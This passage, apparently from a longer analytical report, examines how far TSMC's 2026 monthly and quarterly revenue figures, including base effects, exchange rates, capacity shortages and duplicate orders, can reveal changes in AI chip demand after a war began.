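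Nvidia was more heavily committed than most customers. On February 25, three days before the war, it reported supply commitments of US$95.2 billion, up from US$50.3 billion one quarter earlier, according to Fortune (2026). The total covers all its suppliers, not only TSMC. Nvidia said it had deliberately secured inventory and capacity to meet later demand. Reversing those commitments within a month would have been expensive.

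Nvidia had canceled a large order the year before, though. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to export to China Nvidia's H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for Chinese buyers. Nvidia canceled its H20 orders and gave up its reserved production slots at TSMC, according to reports that TrendForce (2025) summarized. Dunya News, drawing on the same story in The Information, reported that TSMC then used the lines to make chips for other customers.

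Nvidia bore much of the cost. It took a US$4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). So an AI chip order can disappear almost at once, but a customer that cancels may still have to pay for much of what it ordered.

Nvidia's cancellation is hard to see in TSMC's revenue. TSMC's *2025 Monthly Revenue* shows sales rising from NT$839 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to NT$934 billion in the second, when Nvidia canceled. The 18% drop from May to June could have been a delayed effect, but July revenue was back above May's. Revenue also swings this much without any known cancellation. It fell 20.8% from January to February 2026, before the war had begun (TSMC, 2026).

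Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025) reports that Nvidia had changed course again by the end of July 2025 and ordered 300,000 more H20 chips. Huang had said that month that restarting the supply chain would take nine months. Nvidia thus reversed course twice in about four months, while chips from a new order could take more than twice that long to arrive.

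The H20 is an imperfect guide to what the war could have done. The export rule affected one product, and TSMC had other customers waiting. If the war had led all the hyperscalers to cut orders at once, fewer customers would have been ready to use the freed capacity. TSMC's ten largest customers provided 76% of its revenue in 2024, so decisions by a few of them could have changed the total quickly.

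Even then, a moderate cut could have gone unnoticed. If Nvidia, which accounts for about 19% of TSMC's revenue, had refused a quarter of its deliveries in March 2026, TSMC's sales for the month would have been about 5% lower, at roughly NT$395 billion. That would have disappointed analysts, but it would still have been slightly above the middle of the range that TSMC's guidance implied. The actual figure makes a cut of that size unlikely, and a sudden collapse, with several big customers refusing chips at once, very unlikely.

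### The downturn of 2022 and 2023

TSMC's last downturn shows how long its revenue can hold up after demand weakens. In October 2021, near the end of the pandemic boom in electronics, SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC had no free capacity until the end of 2022 and said that people worried about a downturn "need to relax a bit". TSMC had also persuaded more customers than before to pay in advance.

Sales of phones and personal computers weakened in the first half of 2022, and in July TSMC told investors that its customers had begun to reduce their stocks of chips. But TSMC's revenue kept rising into the autumn and stayed close to its peak in the fourth quarter. It then fell by almost a fifth in the first quarter of 2023 and fell again in the second. Monthly revenue was still higher than a year earlier in January and February 2023, and dropped below the previous year's level only in March.

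The delay between weak device sales and a clear fall in TSMC's revenue was therefore about two to three quarters. Production time explains only part of it. When phone sales slow, chip designers keep receiving the wafers they ordered, and their unsold stock grows. They cut orders once they accept that the slowdown will last, and TSMC's sales fall when the wafers already in production run out. Until then, its revenue can look healthy because customers are paying for chips that nobody needs yet. TSMC's sales were therefore a misleading guide to the phone market in the autumn of 2022.

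AI chips could have followed a similar course in 2026. Epoch AI found that Nvidia held US$21.4 billion of inventory at the end of January, valued at what it cost to make, including US$8.8 billion of finished products. Nvidia also reportedly had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably hoped to sell in China once it had permission. Most of the inventory was probably on its way to buyers, since demand was so strong. But TSMC had already been paid, or soon would be, for its work on chips that Nvidia had yet to sell.

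The delay might be longer for AI chips because packaging adds weeks that most phone chips do not need. It might also be shorter, because hyperscalers buy in huge quantities and talk directly to TSMC, which could learn of a fall in demand sooner than it did from millions of phone buyers. If the delay had been the same as in 2022, a fall in demand that began in March 2026 would have become obvious in TSMC's revenue between September and December.

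## What the 35% and 45% growth rates contain

TSMC's revenue can grow without any change in demand for chips if the company raises its prices, the US dollar strengthens, or revenue was unusually low in the same month a year earlier. Most of the quarter's 35% growth came from selling more wafers, which is solid evidence of demand. March's 45% growth is less reliable because it depends heavily on which months of 2025 are used for comparison.

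### Volume, average price and currency

TSMC charges most of its customers in US dollars but reports revenue in New Taiwan dollars. Its growth over a year is therefore the product of three ratios, each of which compares this year's figure with last year's:

revenue growth factor = volume × average price × currency

A growth factor of 1.35 means growth of 35%. Volume is the number of wafers TSMC ships, average price is its US dollar revenue per wafer, and currency is the number of New Taiwan dollars per US dollar. Product mix is part of the average price, so it has no separate term. If wafers from TSMC's newest process nodes, which cost more, become a larger share of its sales, the average price rises even if no customer pays more for the same wafer.

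TSMC publishes its wafer shipments and average exchange rate once a quarter. Dividing dollar revenue by shipments gives the average price. The monthly reports contain only revenue in New Taiwan dollars, so outsiders can break down the 35% quarterly figure but not the 45% monthly figure. The shipments and exchange rates below come from the slides for the April 16 earnings call, TSMC's *2026 First Quarter Earnings Conference* (2026), so investors did not have them on April 10.

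| | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers shipped | 3.259 million | 4.174 million | 1.281 |
| Revenue per wafer | US$7,830 | US$8,600 | 1.098 |
| NT$ per US dollar | 32.88 | 31.59 | 0.961 |
| Revenue | NT$839.25 billion | NT$1,134.10 billion | 1.351 |

The increase in the number of wafers alone would have raised revenue by 28%. The higher average price raised growth to 40.6%, the rate TSMC (2026) reported in US dollars. The dollar was weaker than a year earlier, which reduced growth in New Taiwan dollars to 35.1%.

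The extra wafers show that TSMC delivered much more and did not just charge more. They are weak evidence of AI demand, because TSMC counts wafers in 12-inch equivalents, and a wafer of car chips counts the same as a wafer of AI accelerators.

Rising accelerator sales can also increase revenue per wafer without any change in prices, because TSMC's revenue includes packaging and an AI accelerator needs far more of it than a simple chip does. The 9.8% increase combines higher prices, newer nodes and more packaging, and TSMC does not publish enough data to separate them.

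### How much came from price rises

The research service MacroMicro (2026) attributes part of the quarter's growth to price increases for advanced nodes early in 2026, but does not give their size. On TSMC's April 16 call, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether the company's profits fully reflected its value. Wei treated this as a question about pricing, described customers as partners, and said "we don't change our pricing dramatically", which is consistent with increases of a few percent.

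Suppose TSMC raised prices by 5% in January for all chips made on 7-nanometer and newer nodes, which provided 74% of its wafer revenue. Without the increase, revenue for the quarter would have been about 3.5% lower and would have grown 30% instead of 35%. A 10% increase would account for about 9 of the 35 percentage points.

A 10% price increase is hard to reconcile with revenue per wafer, which rose only 1%, from about US$8,520 in the last quarter of 2025 to US$8,600 in the first quarter of 2026. The price increase alone would have raised it by about 7%, so a cheaper mix of products would have had to lower it by about 6%. The mix probably did become cheaper, since MacroMicro reports that 3-nanometer chips fell from 28% of wafer revenue to 25% after the phone season, but that change seems too small to lower the average by 6%. With a 5% price increase, the mix would have had to lower the average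 by less than 3%, which is easier to believe.

TSMC's gross margin is a second reason to doubt a large price increase. It rose 3.9 percentage points from the previous quarter, which Huang attributed mainly to cost improvements, fuller use of the factories and the exchange rate. If costs per wafer had stayed the same, a 10% price increase would have added about 2.5 points, and he would very likely have mentioned it. A 5% increase would have added 1.3 points, which he might not have mentioned.

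Price increases therefore probably contributed no more than about 5 points of the 35% growth. This is a rough estimate because the 5% price increase is assumed, not reported. The contribution would be smaller if TSMC raised prices only for some customers or only on new orders. TSMC would have agreed a January increase with its customers before the war, so their willingness to pay it is evidence about demand in 2025.

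### Why the quarter has three dollar totals

Sources give TSMC's first-quarter revenue as US$35.6 billion, US$35.7 billion or US$35.9 billion. TSMC published only the New Taiwan dollar figure on April 10, so news organizations converted it using exchange rates from April. Reuters' total of US$35.71 billion implies a rate of NT$31.76 to the dollar, and US$35.6 billion implies about NT$31.86. In its quarterly accounts, TSMC (2026) used the quarter's weighted average exchange rate of NT$31.592, which gives US$35.9 billion.

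The quarterly average is the better choice because TSMC earned the money between January and March. The highest and lowest totals differ by less than 1%, but that difference is almost as large as the amount by which TSMC beat analysts' forecasts.

The exchange rate reduced TSMC's year-over-year revenue growth in New Taiwan dollars but increased its growth from the previous quarter. The US dollar was 3.9% weaker than in the first quarter of 2025 but 1.9% stronger than in the fourth quarter, when it averaged NT$31.01. As a result, revenue growth from the fourth quarter was 8.4% in New Taiwan dollars, compared with 6.4% in US dollars.

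Shum, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, gave the dollar's recent rise as one reason to expect a strong quarter. That rise added about NT$21 billion to revenue, more than the amount by which TSMC beat either consensus figure, but analysts could also follow the exchange rate and had presumably allowed for it. The 35% growth rate compares revenue with 2025, so the recent rise does not explain it.

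March's 45% growth would also have been higher in dollars, at about 51% if the exchange rate had changed by the same percentage in March as in the whole quarter.

By the third quarter, the US dollar was stronger against the New Taiwan dollar than a year earlier. 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, reports that TSMC's revenue rose 50.9% in New Taiwan dollars and 41.2% in US dollars. In half a year, growth had jumped from 35% to 51% in New Taiwan dollars but had barely changed in US dollars, from 40.6% to 41.2%.

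Conversions of a single month's revenue can differ even more. EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026) converts October's revenue to US$17.81 billion, which implies a rate of about NT$33.0 to the dollar. *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026) reports that TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast assumed NT$31.8. At that rate, the same sales would be worth US$18.5 billion, about US$650 million more.

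### The base effect

Investors compare each month with the same month a year earlier to remove seasonal patterns. TSMC's autumn sales, for example, benefit from Apple's orders for new iPhones, which 黃 gives as one reason for the record in October 2026. But the growth rate depends as much on the earlier month as on the recent one. Unusually low revenue a year ago makes growth look high today, which is called the base effect.

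TSMC's monthly revenue was uneven in 2025, so its growth rates swung widely in 2026. In the table, the figures through August 2026 come from the 2025 and 2026 tables of TSMC's monthly revenue. The September figures come from Design & Reuse's *TSMC September 2026 Revenue Report* (2026), and the October figures come from EconoTimes.

| Month | 2025 revenue (NT$ billion) | 2026 revenue (NT$ billion) | Change from previous month | Change from a year earlier |
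|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 293.29 | 401.26 | +19.8% | +36.8% |
| February | 260.01 | 317.66 | −20.8% | +22.2% |
| March | 285.96 | 415.19 | +30.7% | +45.2% |
| April | 349.57 | 410.73 | −1.1% | +17.5% |
| May | 320.52 | 416.98 | +1.5% | +30.1% |
| June | 263.71 | 442.68 | +6.2% | +67.9% |
| July | 323.17 | 467.58 | +5.6% | +44.7% |
| August | 335.77 | 514.81 | +10.1% | +53.3% |
| September | 330.98 | 511.86 | −0.6% | +54.6% |
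| October | 367.47 | 586.89 | +14.7% | +59.7% |

March and April show the effect most clearly. TSMC (2026) reported that revenue in April was only 1.1% lower than in March, yet year-over-year growth dropped from 45.2% to 17.5%. Growth dropped because revenue had jumped 22% from March to April in 2025 (1.452 × 0.989 ÷ 1.222 = 1.175). If revenue in April 2025 had been the same as in March 2025, growth in April 2026 would have been 44%.

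TSMC sold almost the same amount in the month when growth was 45% as a month later, when growth was 17.5%, so neither rate shows whether the war had hurt demand.

In June the base effect raised the growth rate instead. Revenue rose 6.2% from May, a good but unremarkable increase, while year-over-year growth more than doubled to 67.9% because June 2025 had been weak.

Adding months together reduces the problem. Revenue for January and February, almost entirely before the war, was 29.9% higher than a year earlier. For March and April, the first two full months after the war began, it was 30.0% higher. On this measure, growth did not speed up in March. The choice of months still matters, since growth was 35% for January to March but 28% for February to April, both well below 45%.

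### Why some months were unusually weak

A sharp rise in the New Taiwan dollar can explain only part of the 17.7% fall in revenue from May to June 2025, though *TSMC posts record Q2 revenue despite strong currency headwinds* (Chen, 2025) gives it as the cause. The US dollar's average value fell only about 9% over two quarters, from NT$32.88 in the first quarter of 2025 to about NT$29.9 in the third, judging by the growth rates TSMC later reported in the two currencies.

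TSMC must therefore have delivered fewer chips in June 2025, or cheaper ones. Nvidia's cancelled H20 orders may have contributed. Timing probably mattered too. Chen reports that revenue for the whole quarter reached the upper half of TSMC's guidance, so customers may have taken more chips in April and May and fewer in June. One day's sales are about 3% of a month's, so even a short shift in deliveries can noticeably change a monthly growth rate.

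TSMC's revenue fell 20.8% from January to February 2026, partly because February had three fewer days. The shorter month alone would have lowered revenue by about 10%. Average revenue per day still fell by about 12%.

Lunar New Year may explain much of the remaining decline. The holiday began on January 29 in 2025 and on February 17 in 2026, which would have lowered February's growth and raised January's. Customers may also have postponed some deliveries until March, raising that month's growth. But the evidence for a strong holiday effect is mixed, because most of the 2025 holiday fell in January and TSMC's revenue still rose about 5% that month.

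March had 31 days and the first quarter had 90 in both years, so the number of days did not affect either growth rate. Deliveries postponed from February to March could have raised March's 45% growth but not the quarter's 35%, because both months are in the same quarter. Revenue for February and March combined grew 34%.

### The false alarm of November 2025

A low growth rate had earlier led to the opposite mistake. On November 10, 2025, TSMC (2025) reported that October revenue had risen 16.9% from a year earlier, the slowest growth since February 2024. Technology shares had fallen sharply the week before because investors worried that they were overvalued. Outlook Business' *TSMC’s Monthly Sales Growth Hits Lowest Since Feb 2024* (2025) described TSMC's slower growth as "signaling a potential decline in AI demand".

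The same release showed that revenue had risen 11.0% from September, to the highest monthly total in TSMC's history. *TSMC breaks one record after another* (Han, 2025) attributed that record to demand for AI chips. The same number was thus the basis for one report of weakening AI demand and another of strong AI demand.

The base effect explains most of the contradiction. TSMC (2025) had reported growth of 31.4% for September. The two growth rates imply that revenue in October 2024 was about 25% higher than in September 2024, so growth in October 2025 was measured against a much higher base. If revenue had been equal in those two months of 2024, growth in October 2025 would have been 46%, slightly more than in March 2026.

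Outlook Business also reported reasons to doubt its own headline. Jensen Huang had just asked TSMC for more chips and said that Nvidia's business was growing month by month. Wei had told employees that he expected record sales to continue. Both men had an interest in sounding confident, but Huang's request was more direct evidence about demand than TSMC's growth rate was.

TSMC's revenue in November and December 2025 exceeded the range implied by its quarterly forecast. According to Taiwan News, the forecast implied revenue of between NT$309 billion and NT$327.3 billion in each month. The company took in NT$343.6 billion in November and NT$335.0 billion in December. In January 2026, revenue passed NT$400 billion and growth reached 36.8%.

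The worried readers were right that TSMC's growth had slowed. It was 24.5% in November and 20.4% in December, down from roughly 30% in the third quarter. But the company was still selling more than ever, so the slowdown did not mean that demand had fallen.

### What one month's growth rate can show

If the war had cut TSMC's March sales by a tenth, revenue for the month would have been about NT$374 billion, and the company would still have reported growth of 31%. That would have been faster than in February, and a news report could easily have presented it as another strong month. Comparing revenue with TSMC's guidance would have given a better warning, because NT$374 billion was the bottom of the range the guidance implied for March.

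If TSMC had lost a fifth of its March sales, year-over-year growth would have been 16%. That is close to the 16.9% of October 2025, when sales set a record, and the 17.5% of April 2026, when sales were almost the same as the actual March figure. From the growth rate alone, a reader could not have told whether TSMC had lost a lot of business or was being compared with a strong month a year earlier.

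March's 45% growth therefore shows little more than that TSMC's sales did not collapse. The 28% rise in wafer shipments is better evidence of growth, because prices and exchange rates don't affect it. But it counts only the wafers TSMC could deliver, and customers may have wanted many more.

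## What sales can show when factories are sold out

When customers order more chips than a foundry can make, the foundry can sell only what it makes:

units sold = demand or capacity, whichever is smaller

When a company's factories are sold out, a fall in demand reduces its sales only if demand drops below capacity. TSMC could not keep up with orders for its advanced chips in early 2026, so demand for AI chips could have fallen somewhat in March without lowering its revenue, even if production took no time.

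### An invented example

Suppose a foundry can make 100 chips a month and its customers want 130. These numbers are invented and do not describe TSMC.

| Fall in demand | Demand after the fall | Chips sold | Unfilled orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| 15% | 110.5 | 100 | 10.5 |
| 30% | 91 | 91 | 0 |

If demand starts 30% above capacity, a 15% fall in demand leaves sales unchanged because demand still exceeds capacity. A 30% fall reduces sales by 9%. Sales drop only if demand falls by more than 23% (1 − 100/130). Steady sales therefore rule out a fall larger than that, but they are the same whether demand has fallen by 15% or not at all.

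Sales can even grow while demand shrinks. If the foundry raises its capacity to 110 in the same month that demand falls 15%, it sells 10% more chips. In a shortage, sales growth mostly measures how fast a company can add capacity. So some of the 28% rise in TSMC's wafer shipments must come from factories it decided to build years earlier.

TSMC keeps its prices fairly stable, so a moderate fall in demand may not lower them as it would if TSMC sold its capacity to the highest bidder. Wei told investors in July that he was jealous of the memory-chip makers' 86% gross margins, but that TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that. Since TSMC charges well below what the keenest buyers would pay, demand can weaken a good deal before it has any reason to cut prices.

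### TSMC's shortage in the spring of 2026

The shortage began before the war. On January 15, Wei told investors that capacity was "very tight" and that TSMC would have to work extremely hard that year and the next to narrow the gap. When he asked a cloud company whether it had enough electricity for its data centers, it told him to worry about silicon first, because TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

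On April 16, he again described capacity as very tight and expected it to stay that way. A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process node once it reaches a planned level, but it was making an exception for 3-nanometer chips (N3) because of AI demand. It planned three more N3 fabs:

| Location | Planned start of volume production |
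|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona | Second half of 2027 |
| Japan | 2028 |

None of these could add any wafers in 2026. By October, TSMC had brought the Arizona date forward to the third quarter of 2027 and planned another N3 fab in Tainan for 2028, as 张 reports. In the meantime, it could convert 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer work, share capacity between nodes and get more wafers out of existing lines. These measures raise output gradually, so capacity in any one month is close to fixed.

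TSMC can complete only as many AI accelerators as its supply of wafers or packaging allows, whichever is scarcer. Wei said in April that advanced packaging was also very tight, and Counterpoint Research (2026) described it as an increasingly critical constraint on AI chips in the first quarter. By July, Wei was saying that the packaging shortage limited his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, because chips packaged elsewhere would still need TSMC's wafers.

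The shortage could have hidden a fall in demand as large as the gap between demand and supply, which TSMC does not publish. On the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts were assuming that demand for 3-nanometer and newer chips exceeded supply by 30% to 50%. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big". If the analysts were right, demand could have fallen by 23% to 33% before sales of those chips dropped. The gap may have been smaller in March, and some of the orders may not have been real.

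### Which chips were short

The argument applies only to production lines that were sold out. TrendForce's *1Q26 Revenue Ranking among Top 10 Global Foundries* (2026) describes 3-nanometer capacity as severely constrained. DIGITIMES's *台積電AI晶片訂單滿到吞不下 外溢效應持續擴大* (2026), published in July, describes capacity for 4-nanometer chips and CoWoS packaging as constrained too. TSMC counts 4-nanometer chips as part of its 5-nanometer family, which together with the 3-nanometer family provided 61% of its wafer revenue in the first quarter.

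TSMC's older nodes were mostly not short of capacity. Wei said in July that the only scarce mature chips were those related to AI, mainly power-management chips and some sensors. Demand for other consumer parts was weak. The 7-nanometer node, which brought in 13% of wafer revenue, probably had some spare capacity too, since TSMC was using it to support newer nodes.

TSMC's own figures also suggest that some lines had spare capacity. Its first-quarter profit margin beat its forecast partly because it used its factories more fully than it had expected, which it couldn't have done if every line had already been full. TrendForce's website DRAMeXchange reports that TSMC shipped slightly fewer wafers in the last quarter of 2025, when its newest nodes were already in heavy demand.

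A wartime fall in demand for car chips or cheap electronics would therefore have lowered TSMC's sales once it had sold the wafers already in production, but an equal fall in demand for AI accelerators might not have. This made TSMC's revenue a better test of demand for ordinary chips than of the AI demand that interested Bloomberg.

Strong AI demand could also have hidden weak demand for other chips. High-end phones use the same 3-nanometer process as many AI chips, so when a phone company needs fewer wafers, an AI chip designer can buy them instead. DIGITIMES expected customers to switch orders from consumer chips to other uses in the second quarter of 2026. Such a switch would not change the number of wafers TSMC sells.

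### Whether a shortage proves that demand is strong

If a company has more orders than it can fill, demand was strong when customers placed those orders. TSMC's capacity shortage in January is good evidence that AI demand was strong before the war. If TSMC was still short of capacity in April, demand had not collapsed.

But investors wanted to know whether the war was weakening demand, and a shortage can continue while demand falls. In the invented example, a 15% fall in demand cuts unfilled orders by about two-thirds, from 30 to 10.5, yet the foundry is still sold out. To judge the war's effect, investors needed to know whether unfilled orders were growing or shrinking.

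Most of the later evidence suggests demand was growing. On April 16, after almost seven weeks of war, Wei said that demand was still increasing and that TSMC had checked this with the cloud companies. At the annual meeting on June 4, he called the year's growth "insane" and said demand had exceeded supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Two production figures support him. In November 2025, XTB's *TSMC reports the lowest revenue growth in more than a year* (2025) cited a JPMorgan report that Nvidia had asked TSMC to raise 3-nanometer output to 160,000 wafers a month. JPMorgan doubted that TSMC could exceed 145,000 by the end of 2026. *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reports that output had reached as many as 175,000 by June and still fell short of demand. If 160,000 wafers would have satisfied customers in November, demand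 had grown by at least 9% by June. But some of that growth probably came before the war, and Nvidia may have asked only for what it thought TSMC could manage.

TSMC also raised its forecast of equipment purchases for 2026 to 1.5 times the original estimate in the first quarter and 1.9 times by July, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). The second increase came almost entirely during the war. It is stronger evidence of demand than a confident remark because TSMC has to pay for the machines. However, the machines will serve demand in later years, and Wei acknowledged in July that they had become more expensive.

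None of this was in the April 10 release. In October, TSMC's Wei said that customers were still raising their requests while the company expanded, and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

### Customers who order early

A war can also raise orders for a while. A company that fears a helium shortage, blocked shipping or higher prices may buy chips before it needs them. Its orders then look like strong demand, and they fall later as it uses up its stock.

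In the first quarter, some electronics companies ordered early. TrendForce's *Strong AI Demand and Early Consumer Electronics Inventory Build* (2026) found that the supply chains for televisions, PCs and notebooks had sped up production and built stocks of supporting chips, such as those that drive displays. TrendForce expected the effect to last roughly another quarter and thought that hints of price increases later in the year would encourage customers to order sooner.

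The war was probably not the main reason for the early stock-building. TrendForce does not mention it as a cause, and Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) reported TrendForce's forecast of the stock-building on March 12, less than two weeks after the first strikes. TrendForce also warned in that forecast that rising memory prices could reduce demand for consumer devices later in the year, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them early.

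These orders also explain little of TSMC's growth, which TrendForce attributes to AI chips and server processors. The ten largest foundries' combined revenue rose 3.7% from the previous quarter to US$47.95 billion. TSMC's revenue rose 6.3%, while TrendForce's figures imply that the other nine companies' combined revenue fell by about 3%. Early orders helped two Chinese foundries, SMIC and Nexchip, grow by 0.6% and 3.2% in a usually weak quarter.

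There is little sign of similar wartime stockpiling of AI chips. TrendForce reports none, and TSMC's managers reported none on the April or July calls. Stockpiling would also have been difficult because the chips were sold out, so extra orders would mostly have lengthened the queue. New wafers ordered after February 28 would have arrived too late for March sales. Customers could still have sped up delivery of nearly finished chips, but this would not be visible in TSMC's monthly total.

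### Customers who order the same chips twice

Shortages can also inflate orders, even in peacetime. A customer that expects to receive only part of its order may ask for more than it needs, and different chip designers may count on the same sale. Suppose a cloud company plans to buy 100,000 accelerators, and Nvidia expects to sell it 80,000 while Broadcom expects to sell it 50,000. Even if both forecasts are honest, the two designers would together order 30,000 more chips from TSMC than the cloud company plans to buy.

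Wei described this problem in July. He said he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC has to judge how much of the total to believe.

Such orders make a shortage look larger than it is. If 20 of the 130 orders in the invented example were duplicates, real demand would be only 110. Demand could then fall by only 9%, rather than 23%, before the foundry had more capacity than its customers needed. Sales might still stay steady for a few months if customers accepted chips they could not use, as phone chip designers did in 2022.

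TSMC tries to catch duplicates by talking to its customers' customers. If it knows how many accelerators a cloud company plans to buy, it can compare that number with what the competing designers expect to sell. It also makes its own estimate of the whole market instead of adding up customers' requests. Wei said in July that TSMC was checking the progress of data centers, including their buildings, locations and server racks, so that its chips would not end up in storage. In January, he had described similar checks on cooling systems and power supplies, down to turbine makers.

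These checks are more likely to reveal exaggerated orders than to show that a customer has recently changed its mind. A half-finished data center is good evidence that its owner will soon need chips, but it is little help in predicting whether the owner will build another. A cloud company that has begun to reconsider also has a reason to keep quiet, because it could lose its place in the queue.

### What would have revealed a moderate fall sooner

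Several measures respond to a fall in demand while the factories are still full. Outsiders can see very few of them.

| Measure | Likely effect of a moderate fall | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for new orders | Grows more slowly, or shrinks | No, only estimates by analysts and trade media |
| Extra charges for rush orders | Fall or disappear | No, only unconfirmed reports |
| Reserved capacity that customers give back | Increases | No, apart from occasional leaks |
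| Customers' chip inventories | Rise, if they keep accepting deliveries | Yes, in listed companies' quarterly accounts |

Lead times can keep getting longer even after demand falls. In the invented example, 30 unfilled orders a month add about nine days to the queue every month. After a 15% fall in demand, the queue still grows, but by only about three days a month, so a report that lead times were "still getting longer" would be accurate both before and after the fall.

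Rush charges should react faster to weaker demand, because customers have little reason to pay for priority if they expect the queue to disappear soon. XTB reported in November 2025, citing market sources, that some customers were paying up to twice the standard rate for priority and that about 10% of TSMC's production was sold on such terms. If this is right, revenue is slightly more sensitive to demand than the example suggests. If the average extra charge was 50% of the standard price, losing it on a tenth of production would cut revenue by almost 5%, even with every line full. But the claim is unconfirmed, and 10% seems high because priority service works only if most customers wait.

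Capacity that customers give back may be the most direct sign of weaker demand, but TSMC can unintentionally hide it by reassigning the capacity to another customer, as it reportedly did after Nvidia canceled its H20 orders in 2025. Outsiders usually depend on TSMC's word. *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cliff Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, said in November 2026 that customers had not adjusted their AI chip orders. The article also describes unconfirmed reports that TSMC had begun to set credit limits and might ask some customers to pay in advance to keep their capacity. If the reports are true, TSMC had become more worried about whether those customers could pay, even though their orders had not changed.

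Customers' inventories are the only measure in the table that investors can check for themselves, but they are hard to interpret. A chip designer's inventory may rise because its chips are not selling or because it is preparing to launch a new product. The figures are also published late. On April 10, Nvidia's latest published inventory figure was from the end of January, a month before the war began.

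## What the full results of April 16 added

TSMC published its full first-quarter results on April 16, adding a breakdown by type of chip. On its earnings call the same day, it also gave forecasts that took the war into account.

### Where the growth came from

TSMC divides most of its revenue among five markets. The fourth-quarter shares in the table below are the ones TSMC gave in January. The last column estimates how much each market added to or subtracted from revenue, by multiplying fourth-quarter revenue (NT$1,046.09 billion, according to TSMC) by the market's share and its growth rate.

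| Market | Share, Q4 2025 | Share, Q1 2026 | Change from previous quarter | Approximate change (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | 55% | 61% | +20% | +115 |
| Smartphones | 32% | 26% | −11% | −37 |
| Internet of things | 5% | 6% | +12% | +6 |
| Automotive | 5% | 4% | −7% | −4 |
| Digital consumer electronics | 1% | 1% | +28% | +3 |
| Other, and rounding | 2% | 2% | | +5 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | +8.4% | +88 |

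HPC revenue rose by about NT$115 billion (1,046.09 × 0.55 × 0.20), while total revenue rose by only NT$88 billion, so revenue from everything else fell by about NT$27 billion. Because TSMC rounds its percentages, the HPC increase could be as low as NT$111 billion, which is still more than the total increase. The stronger US dollar accounts for about 2 percentage points of HPC's 20% growth.

The April 16 revenue breakdown makes it very unlikely that strong phone sales had hidden a weak quarter for AI chips, which was still a possibility on April 10. Phone revenue fell to about NT$295 billion, mostly because it was coming off a seasonal peak, but it was still about 7% above its 2025 quarterly average. HPC revenue was about NT$692 billion, 26% above its 2025 quarterly average.

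The breakdown by process node is harder to interpret. The 3-nanometer share of wafer revenue fell to 25% after the phone season, while the 5-nanometer share rose from 35% to 36%. If wafer revenue grew as fast as total revenue, sales of 3-nanometer chips fell only about 3%, much less than phone revenue. In that case, HPC customers probably took some of the wafers phone companies no longer needed.

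Revenue from nodes older than 7-nanometer grew fastest. Their share rose from 23% to 26%, which implies that their revenue grew by roughly a fifth in one quarter. TSMC did not explain this on the call. AI data centers' need for power-management chips and television and PC makers' early stock-building may both have contributed.

TSMC gives these breakdowns only by quarter. They can't show whether HPC sales changed in March, after the war began.

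### How much of HPC was AI

HPC is much broader than AI, so its growth does not measure AI demand. TSMC has a narrower category, AI accelerators. On the April call, Jeff Su, its head of investor relations, defined these as the GPUs, custom AI chips and stacked-memory controllers that customers use to train or run AI in data centers.

That definition leaves out central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every server. AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, need more CPUs than chatbots do. Charles Shi of the investment bank Needham asked whether TSMC would start to include CPUs. Wei answered that TSMC could not tell which CPUs were for AI servers and which were for conventional ones, so it would continue to leave them all out, though it might reconsider "someday later".

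The omission became more important during the year. In July, TSMC said CPUs for AI agents were adding to chip demand, and it was working with customers to balance the supply of wafers between CPUs and accelerators. If a customer moved wafers from accelerators to CPUs, TSMC's accelerator revenue would fall even if the customer's spending on AI did not.

In January, TSMC said accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of its 2025 revenue. It did not update the share in April or July, so the first-quarter amount can only be estimated. The table gives estimates under three assumptions, with "high-teens" taken to mean 17% to 19%.

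| Assumption about accelerators | Share of Q1 2026 revenue | Revenue (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Their share stayed at the low end of the 2025 range | 17% | 193 |
| They grew from their 2025 average at TSMC's long-term forecast rate | 19–22% | 215–245 |
| They supplied the entire HPC increase from the previous quarter | 26–28% | 293–314 |

The middle row starts from TSMC's 2025 revenue of US$122 billion, which implies accelerator sales of US$5.2 billion to US$5.8 billion in an average quarter. TSMC forecast in January that accelerator revenue would grow by a "mid-to-high-fifties" percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. Growth at that rate for seven and a half months, from the middle of 2025 to the middle of the first quarter, gives US$6.8 billion to US$7.7 billion.

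About a fifth of revenue is the most reasonable estimate. The bottom row is probably too high because it leaves no growth for CPUs and networking chips. It also assumes that accelerators had the same share in the fourth quarter as in all of 2025. A wider definition of AI would give a larger figure, but nobody outside TSMC can say how much larger, and even TSMC cannot separate the CPUs.

If accelerators were a fifth of revenue, a 10% shortfall in their sales would have reduced the total by only 2%, from US$35.9 billion to US$35.2 billion. Revenue would still have matched the midpoint of TSMC's January guidance.

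### Memory prices and weaker phone sales

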